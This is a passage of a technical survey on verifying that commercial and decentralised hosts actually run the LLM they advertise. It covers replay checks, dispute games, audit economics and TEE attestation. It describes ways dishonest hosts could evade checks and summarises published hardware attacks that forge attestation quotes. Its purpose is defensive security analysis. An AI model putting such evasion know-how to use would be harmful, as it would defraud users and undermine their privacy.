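At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so Token-DiFR works on any public service without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried it on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a host's set-up but is not by itself evidence of fraud.

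### Cheating when the test is public

A host that knows the test can let a small model write the answer and then run the large model once over the finished text. The internal values it reports are genuine, so they pass TopLoc and Activation-DiFR. They should also pass SVIP, which checks only the prompt. This would save roughly half the computation in the running example and much more for long answers.

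To catch this, a verifier also has to check the choice of tokens, as Token-DiFR does directly. In VeriLLM, the verifier of the last layers checks that the model would have picked the reported token, and the validators for *INTELLECT-2* ran separate sampling checks alongside TopLoc. A host could correct every token that the large model would have chosen differently, but its answer would then be right. Serving programs already use this approach, called speculative decoding, legitimately to save time.

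Simpler statistical tests are easier to fool. One measures how probable the host's tokens are, on average, under the real model. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed model until this average matched the real model's, and the test then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model. A host can also defeat spot checks at temperature zero by serving the real model only for those requests.

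Sun and colleagues tested attacks on their own system. When the system used no secret, a host could forge the 4-kilobyte output 99.9% of the time. Even with a secret, a host can train an adapter that makes a small model's values resemble the large one's, so the platform has to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. A host can also pose as a user to collect secrets and learn to decode new ones. After collecting 200,000, it could decode 12% to 40% of new ones, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues treat a system as secure until an attack succeeds half the time, which is a lenient standard.

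*TopLoc* raises the possibility that a customer could attack an honest host by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that the host fails the check. A competitor would have a reason to do this if hosts were fined for failing.

Averaging also makes it hard to detect a single altered token. A smart contract may pay out when the model answers "yes", but changing that one token hardly affects an average over 1,000 tokens. Checking the token separately would help, but the host could still choose either answer when the scores for "yes" and "no" are within rounding error of each other.

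The detection rates apply only to the substitutions that each team tested. The TopLoc researchers expect that small prompt changes and light retraining would be much harder to detect, and a host could use either to bias answers without changing the model much. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no strict security guarantee, unlike a cryptographic proof.

### Who can run these checks

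For every method except SVIP, the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and answer, and enough GPU memory to run the model. The 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-32B alone take up about 64 GB. VeriLLM reduces this burden by giving each verifier only some of the layers. Token-DiFR also requires the host to disclose how it samples tokens and, above temperature zero, to accept a seed from the user.

A check can need less data if the verifier has the same type of GPU as the host. To detect 8-bit storage in Qwen3-30B-A3B with near-perfect accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used NVIDIA's H200, and 7.25 bytes when the host used the older A100.

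Outsiders can't use these replay methods on a closed model because they don't have its weights, but the provider can use them to find its own mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had degraded its service for weeks by preventing the most likely tokens from being chosen.

SVIP users don't need the weights, but they have to trust the platform. The platform trains the networks, sets the threshold and hands out the secrets, so it could help a dishonest host pass the check.

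A smart contract can't run any of these checks for a large model, though it can compare a few sampled values that others submit. It has to rely on results reported by verifiers with GPUs, who may skip the work or collude with the host.

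## Audits, disputes and financial penalties

A smart contract can't run a large model, but it can determine which of two GPU owners is wrong when they disagree about a computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs in the early 2010s. Several hosts run the same job, and a referee with very little computing power settles any disagreement by recomputing a tiny part of the job. A host found to be wrong usually forfeits a deposit.

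### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps. Each party can commit to the state of the machine's memory after any step with a Merkle root. A host and a challenger agree on the starting state but not on the state after step 1,024, because the host cheated in step 700. The search goes as follows:

1. Both parties give their state after step 512. The states match, so the first difference comes later.
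2. Their states after step 768 differ, so the first difference lies between steps 513 and 768.
3. Their states after step 640 match, which leaves steps 641 to 768.
4. Seven more comparisons, after steps 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, leave only step 700.
5. The referee takes the state after step 699, which both parties accept, carries out step 700 and sees whose result is right.

The search takes ten rounds because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A trillion steps would take only 40 rounds. The host can't escape by lying about the states in between, because the remaining range always starts with a state that the honest party accepts and ends with one that it rejects. The last remaining step must therefore contain a false claim. To check that step, the referee needs only the parts of memory that it uses and the hashes that connect them to the Merkle root.

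### opML and Verde

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a smart contract settles disputes. The host posts its answer on the blockchain, and the answer becomes final unless someone successfully challenges it within a set period. The developers compile the model's program twice, once for fast hardware and once for a simple simulated processor. The contract can simulate a single instruction on that processor.

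The simulated processor can use at most 4 GB of memory, but the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model takes up about 26 GB, so the search has two phases. The parties first look for the operation where their results differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and can use GPUs for this. They then translate only that operation into instructions for the simulated processor and search within those instructions, loading data as needed.

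opML relies on four assumptions. At least one honest party must check each answer and challenge a wrong one in time. The computation must be deterministic, which opML achieves with whole-number arithmetic and a software version of floating-point arithmetic. The data needed for a dispute must be available, and nobody may be able to block the challenger's messages to the contract.

One honest checker is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. If half of all validators are dishonest, ten chosen independently have only about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of all being dishonest. However, honest validators only provide this protection if they actually do the checks.

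Conway and colleagues ran the LLaMA model on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory, but they did not publish timings for a complete dispute. For many uses, the waiting time is a bigger problem. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as the typical challenge period, which is too long for a contract that must settle a trade immediately. Dishonest challengers can prolong the wait by starting one dispute after another, though each challenger loses a deposit.

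*Fortytwo* (2025) reports that ORA, a service that uses opML to supply smart contracts with model outputs, has processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This is weak evidence of security, since a wrong answer would go undetected if nobody checked it.

In Gensyn's system, described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), the client pays at least two hosts to do every job, so disagreements come to light without anyone having to look for them. Verde mainly targets training but also covers inference. In a training dispute, each host sends a list of hashes, usually fewer than 100, and the referee looks for the first mismatch instead of halving the range each time. The hosts then rerun the disputed stretch and record it in more detail. With 20 checkpoints at each level, these reruns add less than 6% to the original work.

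Eventually the dispute narrows to a single operation. The hosts may disagree about its place in the model, its inputs or its output. The referee can settle the first two by checking the model's description and some hashes, and has to run the operation only if the output is disputed. Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

If at least one host is honest, the referee accepts the right answer. If all are dishonest, the referee can expose all but one and then accepts the remaining host's wrong answer. Determinism makes accepting a wrong answer more likely, because two hosts who independently decided to run the same smaller model would get identical answers and no dispute would begin.

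Using two hosts doubles the total computing time, and the reproducible GPU operators that Gensyn built for Verde roughly double it again. They increased the running time of Llama-8B on an NVIDIA A100 by 98%. The operators that Arun and colleagues tested also support only 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Qwen2.5-32B would take up 128 GB in this format, more than the 80 GB on their largest GPU.

Solberg's whole-number program would suit the 4,096-token request better. Two hosts could run it for 0.26 cents of GPU rental in total, compared with 6.4 cents for one host to prove the answer cryptographically. Whole numbers would also make it easier to use a smart contract as the referee, which Arun and colleagues have left for later because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

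### Getting the checkers to check

opML saves the cost of a second host but depends on volunteers to check the answers, and the better the hosts behave, the less reason anyone has to check them. Conway and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma. In their model, a check costs C, and a validator who catches a cheat earns R. If a wrong answer gets through, the validator loses L and the host gains B. A host that a validator catches loses its stake S. Neither side then has a single best strategy, so both act at random:

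chance that the host cheats = C / (R + L)

chance that the validator checks = (B + C) / (B + S)

If a check costs 0.1 cents, catching a cheat earns the validator $10 and L is zero, the host cheats on one answer in 10,000. The stake S isn't in the first formula, so a larger stake doesn't change the rate of cheating unless the reward for catching a cheat grows with it. A larger stake does make validators check less often.

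opML addresses this with an "attention challenge". The host first publishes only a hash of its answer combined with its own address. Each validator combines the answer they computed with their own address and hashes the result. If the hash falls below a threshold, the validator has to respond or pay a penalty. Those who haven't run the model can't tell whether they need to respond.

Checking is then worthwhile for a validator if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a check. If a check costs 0.1 cents, a 1 in 1,000 chance and a penalty slightly over $1 would be enough. Conway and colleagues estimate that the locked-up money and transaction fees would cost a validator 0.2 cents per request, which is more than the cost of renting a GPU to run the request on Qwen2.5-32B. A validator could also get the answer from a friend who had run the model.

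VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, requires verifiers to provide evidence that they ran the model. Verifiers first commit to internal values from their own run. A random draw then decides which values they have to reveal, and a smart contract compares them. Since everyone commits before anyone reveals, a lazy verifier can't copy the others. Inference and verification jobs also have the same format, so the machines that receive them can't distinguish the two. A wrong verdict by the verification committee can be appealed once, to a newly drawn committee. The design assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest.

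### How many audits are enough

A market can make cheating unprofitable without checking every answer. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market uses random audits. It holds back each payment for some days, and if an auditor catches a worker cheating, the worker loses all the payments still on hold.

Suppose that cheating on one job gains the worker g, for example in saved electricity. An auditor checks the job with probability p and recognises cheating with probability d. The worker then loses a deposit B, if there is one, and the pending earnings E. The expected profit from cheating is g − p·d·(B + E), so cheating doesn't pay if

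p·d·(B + E) ≥ g.

If this is true of every job, no plan for repeated cheating is profitable either, because no attempt raises the expected profit.

A worker who completes λ jobs a day at a price r, with payments on hold for W days, has E = r·λ·W at stake. Lin and Zhang assume that g is at most r, because an honest worker who makes a profit must be spending less than r on each job. Without a deposit, the condition becomes p ≥ 1/(d·λ·W). Multiplying by λ gives the number of audits per day:

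p·λ ≥ 1/(d·W) = 1/(0.9 × 7) ≈ 0.16

for a seven-day window and 90% detection. With a safety factor of 2, this comes to about 0.32 replays per worker per day, or roughly one every three days.

The number of jobs no longer appears in the formula. Busier workers have more money on hold, so a smaller share of their jobs needs auditing. For a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day, auditing one job in 6,300 is enough. If every job were the 4,096-token request, the GPU rental would be about $1.40 a day and the audits would add 0.02 cents.

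The worker must not know in advance which jobs an auditor will check. The market therefore logs a receipt for each job before anyone publishes a random number for that period. It audits the job if a hash of the receipt and the random number falls below a threshold. Anyone can repeat this calculation, which prevents the operator from secretly exempting workers it favours.

New workers have little to lose, so the market audits all of their first jobs and lowers the audit rate as their earnings build up. A newcomer who does 2,000 jobs a day would have about 21 jobs replayed before reaching the normal rate. The first job also requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment.

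### The cost of accusing honest workers

An auditor may also wrongly flag an honest job, with probability f. The worker then loses E, so honest workers lose an average of p·f·E per job. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, p = r/(d·E), this loss is r·f/d. Honest workers therefore lose a share f/d of their income, regardless of the market's size or how long it holds their money.

If honest workers tolerate losing at most 1% of their income and d is 90%, the false-flag rate f can be at most 0.9%. If f were 1%, they would lose 1.1%. Auditing less would reduce the loss but make cheating profitable, so no audit rate would both deter cheating and keep the loss within 1%. The safety factor of 2 doubles the audits and therefore the losses, which lowers the limit on f to 0.45%.

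This limit is hard to meet with the approximate tests that compare floating-point runs. VeriLLM's test, for example, wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. Appeals can reduce wrongful penalties. The limit on f is also looser if cheating saves a worker much less than the full payment. If it saved only half, the worker would need half as many audits, so the limit would double.

### What the calculation takes for granted

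The condition deters a rational worker who cheats to save on computing, but someone who wants a particular false answer may have far more to gain. At BeeNet's published prices, a home GPU that generated 400 tokens a second around the clock would earn about $13.50 a week. Even if an auditor checked every job and caught 90% of cheating, a false answer worth more than about $12 would be profitable. Such audits could protect a batch of translations, but not a contract that pays out $10,000 when a model answers "yes".

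The money on hold must also be valuable to the worker. BeeNet calculates earnings in internal credits, which are worth only what workers can exchange them for. Services that hold deposits in their own coin face a related risk, because news of widespread cheating may make the coin's price collapse and reduce the value of the deposits just when they are needed.

Someone honest has to release payments and enforce penalties. BeeNet's operator runs the audits itself, so for now workers have to trust it. An operator that kept forfeited earnings would profit from false accusations. Lin and Zhang propose that the operator hand over record-keeping, judging and payments to others in stages, with published evidence at each stage. A smart contract could make the payments automatically, but it would still rely on someone to report the verdicts honestly.

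Those verdicts must arrive before the market releases the money. A short delay before payment can be enough if audits are frequent. If an auditor checks one job in 1,000, half a day is enough for a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day. Seven days leaves more time for appeals but makes workers wait longer for their pay. If a contract has already acted on a false answer, a later penalty doesn't undo the damage.

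The auditor must not collude with the worker. If half of the auditors would cover up for a cheat and the market assigned them at random, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%. The market would then need twice as many audits, and honest workers would lose twice as much to false flags. Lin and Zhang suggest that several independent auditors check the same job, but they leave collusion as an open problem.

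### Proof of Sampling and fake identities

The company Hyperbolic includes collusion in its calculation. In the protocol that Zhang and Wang propose in *Proof of Sampling* (2024), the auditors are other servers in the network. A random server answers the request, and with probability p the protocol then picks a second one to repeat it. The user compares hashes of the two answers. Honesty is the best strategy for every server if

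p > C / ((1 − q)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of computing an answer, R the reward for it, S the penalty for cheating and q the largest share of servers that could be working together. If computing costs 0.07 cents, the reward is 0.1 cents, the penalty is $1 and q is 10%, about one request in 1,300 needs a second server. If q is 90%, it is about one in 140.

Fake identities are dangerous because q is a share of servers, and one person can register many servers. Requiring a deposit for each server makes this expensive. The Open Inference Market instead deters workers from creating fake identities by starting each new one with nothing on hold and auditing it frequently. This doesn't stop someone from registering many fake auditors, so the market also needs a way to decide who can be an auditor.

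Zhang and Wang assume that two dishonest servers never give the same answer unless they collude. This assumption has the same weakness as using two hosts in Verde, because the servers share a random seed and could give the same answer by independently choosing the same smaller model. The formula also treats the reward as the only gain from undetected cheating, so it doesn't cover bribes. When two answers differ, all the servers vote on who cheated and two thirds of them have to agree, so a single honest server can start a dispute but can't win it alone.

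### Borrowing Ethereum's deposits

A new network may struggle to attract large deposits. EigenLayer addresses this through restaking, in which people who have staked ether to secure Ethereum can pledge the same ether to other services and lose some of it if they break a service's rules. EigenAI is one such service for language models, and Ellis (2025) reported that it launched in alpha in September 2025.

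*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator runs the model, encrypts the request and answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt. During a challenge window, anyone can ask a few verifiers for a light audit, which carries no penalty, or start a full challenge. In a full challenge, a committee drawn according to stake decrypts the request inside TEEs, runs the model again and compares the answers byte by byte.

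EigenAI's verification requires deterministic inference. On H100 GPUs, 10,000 test runs gave identical results, and determinism made requests take only about 1.8% longer. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so operators and verifiers must use the same type of GPU.

Alves and colleagues state that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but not to ensure that it is punished. Their security assumptions require at least two thirds of the stake to behave honestly. An operator loses stake unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm its answer, so just over a third of the members could have an honest operator punished. In opML, by contrast, the contract recomputes the disputed instruction and doesn't need to count votes.

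Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, identify another problem with services that take only part of a cheat's stake. If each penalty is 20% of what remains, a stake of $100 loses $20 the first time, $16 the second and $12.80 the third. The savings from cheating don't shrink, so a stake that is just large enough to deter one instance of cheating may not deter a long series of them. The stake has to be larger by a factor of

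1 + δ·c·α / (1 − δ),

where c is the chance of an audit, α is the fraction lost and δ measures how much the operator values the next day's business. With δ = 0.95, c = 1% and α = 20%, the factor is 1.038, so 3.8% more stake closes the gap.

Shang and colleagues estimate that constant cheating could raise an operator's income by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on a third service, Sertn. The EigenAI figure looks too high, because their formula gives about 0.9% with the parameters above and the saving they use to represent an EigenAI-type service, a quarter of the fee.

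The estimates also assume that operators hold only just enough stake to deter them from cheating once. Shang and colleagues' model requires a stake of only about 130 times the reward, but operators in their data hold 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. Operators with typical stakes therefore probably pose little risk of repeated cheating, provided that audits take place at the assumed rate.

Taking the whole stake after one offence would also close the gap, but a single false accusation would ruin an honest operator. Shang and colleagues instead propose more audits for suspicious operators, larger penalties for those with bad records and delays in withdrawing stake. In their simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

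### Bittensor's scores

Bittensor pays miners according to the scores validators give them and doesn't require evidence of which model produced an answer, though a subnet's owner can set stricter rules. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's new coins, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

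The protocol combines the scores using Yuma Consensus, which limits the influence of unusually high scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators holding at least half of the stake met or exceeded, and reduces all higher scores to that level. It then adds up the scores, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Validators with only 40% of the stake support a score of 0.9, but those with 75% support at least 0.5, so the first validator's score falls to 0.5. The miner's total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.475. If the first validator held 51%, its score of 0.9 would stand, and it could raise any miner's score alone.

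Scores of this kind measure whether validators like an answer, not whether the promised model produced it. A miner could run a cheaper model if the validators' questions didn't reveal the difference. When an automated judge does the scoring, miners can also learn to produce answers it scores highly. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* warns that a similar scheme, Proof of Quality, could reward nonsense that scores well.

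Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority.

Most of these wallets belonged to miners, whose stake doesn't count when validators score them, so the figures exaggerate how unequal the voting is. But among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun compare control by such a majority to a 51% attack on Bitcoin, which can reverse payments. A majority in a Bittensor subnet can decide which miners earn money, but it can't rewrite the blockchain, because the Rao Foundation runs the nodes that maintain it.

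Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their own stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their trust scores, which reflect how much validators agree about them. They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. However, higher rewards may instead lead to larger stakes, since miners who earn more coins have more to stake, and the payment formula Lui and Sun describe doesn't include a miner's own stake.

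On Bittensor, lazy verifiers can copy scores. Validators earn more when their scores agree with those of the validators holding most of the stake, so they can save work by copying scores that others have already published. Lui and Sun mention this "weight copying" but did not measure how common it is. They suggest tying validators' pay more closely to how well their scores match the consensus, but this could encourage copying instead, since copied scores match the consensus very well. A more direct remedy would be to keep scores secret until all validators have committed to them, as VeriLLM does with internal values.

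Bittensor changed its economics on 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new coins among the subnets. The division now depends on where coin holders stake, so concentration may have changed since. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among many wallets, and an open network cannot reliably detect that they belong to the same person.

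## Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a client check a host's software before sending a prompt, whereas audits and penalties come after the host has answered. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area and signs a statement of which code is loaded there. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

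The statement contains a measurement, a hash that the machine builds up in stages as it starts. Each new piece of software, with hash h, changes the running value m to

m′ = H(m ‖ h),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so changing one file changes the result. The processor signs the measurement together with a short field that the program inside the TEE can fill in. This signed record is a quote.

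### Seven checks, in order

Suppose that a client wants to send the 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B on an attested host. Its software should do the following:

1. Send a random number, or nonce, and check that the quote contains it. Without a nonce, someone who broke into a TEE once could save its quote and keys and show them to new clients indefinitely.
2. Check the signature on the processor's quote, follow the certificates up to Intel or AMD, and reject outdated firmware. If the client skips this, any computer can make up a quote. In May 2026, Miller's registry of attested hosts, *Is private inference real yet?*, noted that Phala's checking program read the verdicts of Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services without checking their signatures.
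3. Check the GPU's own evidence. NVIDIA builds a signing key into each GPU at the factory, and its verification service compares the GPU's report with known good values. Without this step, the protected processor could pass the prompt to a GPU whose memory the host can read.
4. Check that the quote contains the hash of the public key that will encrypt the prompt. Otherwise, a gateway can forward a genuine quote, substitute its own key and read everything. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the gateway can pass the client's nonce on to a real TEE. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes designs that bind only a nonce as weak for this reason.
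5. Compare the measurement with one computed from the published source code. If the client skips this, the quote may be a genuine record of a program that copies every prompt to the host.
6. Check the model. The weights are usually separate files, so the measurement covers them only if the measured code contains their hash and compares the files with it. The client should also check the name of the model served, as the program that caught NEAR AI's swap did.
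7. Encrypt the prompt with the key from step 4 and send it. A client that sends the prompt first may discover a problem only after the host has read it.

These checks can take longer than the request. The registry's probes of four working NEAR AI models each took 2.0 to 5.6 seconds, while SGLang runs the 4,096-token request in about one second. A client can save time by checking once and keeping the connection open. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as a step that typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay later requests. But a client that distrusts the host can't rely on a check that the host ran at start-up.

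The TEE can also produce evidence that other people can check. On 0G (2026), a decentralised computing network, each machine generates a signing key inside the TEE and signs every answer with it. Anyone with the quote can check the answer later without the weights or a GPU. A smart contract can do the same if its developers have decided which quotes to accept. A signature is less than 100 bytes, compared with 134.8 MiB for Solberg's cryptographic proof.

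### Listing approved measurements on a blockchain

Every software update changes the measurement, so clients need a current list of acceptable values. A smart contract gives everyone the same list, whereas a host that published it on its own website could show different lists to different people. NEAR AI uses a contract on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, that publishes the hash of each newly approved configuration.

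If a smart contract holds the list of approved versions, a host that approves a special version to record one customer's prompts leaves public evidence. Auditors can also see which versions were approved on a given day. An append-only public log would do the same, so a contract is mainly useful when other contracts need to read the list, for example before accepting a signed answer.

The contract's list of approved code doesn't show that the code is trustworthy, and whoever controls the contract can add to it. The list also has no effect unless someone checks attestation quotes against it. The registry found in May 2026 that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved configurations, so it would accept any up-to-date Intel TDX machine. The open-source client hermes made up for this by keeping its own list of exact hashes, so after an update it refuses to connect until someone has reviewed the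 new version.

### From a valid quote to a trustworthy run

A client that has completed all seven steps still can't conclude that the right model ran and that nobody else read the prompt. For that, four more things have to be true:

1. Only a genuine chip knows the key that signed the quote.
2. The chip prevents the machine's owner from reading or altering protected memory.
3. The measurement covers everything that can affect the run.
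4. The measured code has no back doors or exploitable bugs.

If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and an attestation quote looks the same whether or not they hold. Researchers have found each assumption to be false in at least one system.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and the processor encrypts data before sending it there. Today's server TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address. If they also know what some of the ciphertexts stand for, they can build a dictionary and read secrets without breaking the cipher.

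In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail use it only to observe memory traffic. Battering RAM uses it to alter the signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory, which gives the attacker access to protected data.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Affected protections and chips |
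|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key in 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

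Someone who steals an attestation key can use it to sign false quotes on any computer. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that had passed as fully up to date and used it against dstack, Phala's software for running programs inside TDX. They ran two applications without a TEE, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. For NVIDIA's, they presented genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer, so they didn't need to break one.

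A client that followed all seven steps could have accepted such a host, because the forged quote has a valid signature and can include the client's nonce, the attacker's encryption key and the measurement of the honest program.

On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows that the attestation key is also vulnerable on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack uses software alone to extract the processor's root secret, which lets an attacker forge quotes for any firmware version.

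### When the owner is the attacker

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that cloud customers who use a TEE don't trust the hosting company's software or administrators, but do trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware. This assumption is reasonable, though not perfect, for a large company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

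On a network that anyone can join, the node operator has physical access to the machine and is also the person the TEE is meant to guard against. Operators can attack the hardware at home for as long as they like, on a machine they bought for the purpose. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain projects use TEEs to avoid trusting operators, while the chips' designers assume that operators will keep the machines safe.

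Running Qwen2.5-7B in place of the 32B version saves very roughly 0.05 cents on the 4,096-token request, so $1,000 of equipment would pay for itself after about two million requests. That is around 8 billion tokens, or three to five hours of the traffic that Phala received from OpenRouter in the weeks before 11 November 2026. Reading customers' prompts might be worth far more than this saving.

Chip makers exclude these attacks from their guarantees. Intel says that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against that attacker altering or replaying data. It assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical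 Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to the technique behind Battering RAM. According to noze, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 GPU lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope.

Some networks claim stronger protection than the chip makers guarantee. In March 2026, 0G announced that a machine's physical owner could not inspect, copy or modify data during computation, and called unauthorised access "physically impossible at the hardware level". Its machines use Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. The TEE.fail attack had broken TDX more than four months earlier, and Intel had said that its guarantee did not cover such attacks.

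WireTap used forged attestation quotes to obtain keys that decrypted contract data across two networks, Phala and Secret. Phala (2025) replied on 30 September that its network was unaffected because only a closed group of machines held the master key. It still shut down its SGX machines and moved to NVIDIA's confidential computing and TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail, made public four weeks later, broke several systems, including Phala's dstack. The move took Phala off the DDR4 servers that WireTap had targeted, but TDX has the same weakness, deterministic encryption.

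Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, so the weakness can't be patched. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this variation in its server chips so that they could protect up to a terabyte. Newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops someone from passively watching memory traffic.

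### Showing where a chip is

Later defences are meant to show that a machine is somewhere an attacker can't reach. An ordinary attestation quote doesn't show this, because it identifies the code but not the machine's location. Most proposals use each processor's unique identifier. An organisation publishes or signs a list of identifiers for the processors in its buildings, and the client checks that the identifier in the quote is on the list.

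This also works against a stolen key. The chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, so a forged quote still carries the identifier of the attacker's own chip. Sakurai measured the extra check at about 5 milliseconds.

| Defence | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud providers (VLEK) | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD |
| Google's host registry | Google | Intel TDX |
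| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the client trusts | Intel, AMD, Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, using a separate security module | Protected virtual machines on hosts with such a module |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Processors in its shared registry |

Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, has already added Google's registry to its tool for checking quotes. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which links the quote to records from a security module that also measures the host. This adds 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai, and introduces the module's own vulnerabilities.

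All these methods depend on the organisation's physical security. They don't help if an employee attaches an interposer, or if someone extracted a key before the organisation bought the machine. Sakurai suggests resetting the chip's identity data at installation, if the chip allows this.

The larger difficulty for decentralised hosting is that someone must vouch for the building that houses the machine. A certificate signed by a home GPU owner shows only that the potential attacker owns the machine. An open network can therefore protect prompts from its node operators only by restricting membership to machines in places that users trust. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to doing this without relying on one company, but its members have to see machines in person or collect other evidence before they vote, which makes it hard for an anonymous participant to join.

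### What the measurement leaves out

Even if the hardware is secure, the host can influence the run through data that the measurement doesn't cover. One example is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware to let an AI model summarise messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, isn't supposed to be able to read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues that the security company found before the launch, including eight of high severity.

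One problem was a configuration file that the system loaded after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load malicious code, for instance to send every message to another server. The measurement would still have matched the published one. Meta now restricts the characters that settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings.

The measurement also left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor, the host's software for running virtual machines, supplies these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the virtual machine would have accepted the device. Meta wrote a start-up program that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

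Two other flaws were in the client's checks. The client accepted the firmware's own report of its security updates rather than the version in AMD's signed certificate, so compromised firmware could pass as up to date. The quotes also contained no nonce, so an attacker with a stolen quote and its keys could have run a fake server anywhere and collected messages from everyone who connected to it. Meta corrected both flaws.

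Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partially fixed four before the launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why. Outsiders still can't fully reproduce the system from its source, which limits how well they can carry out step 5 of the checklist.

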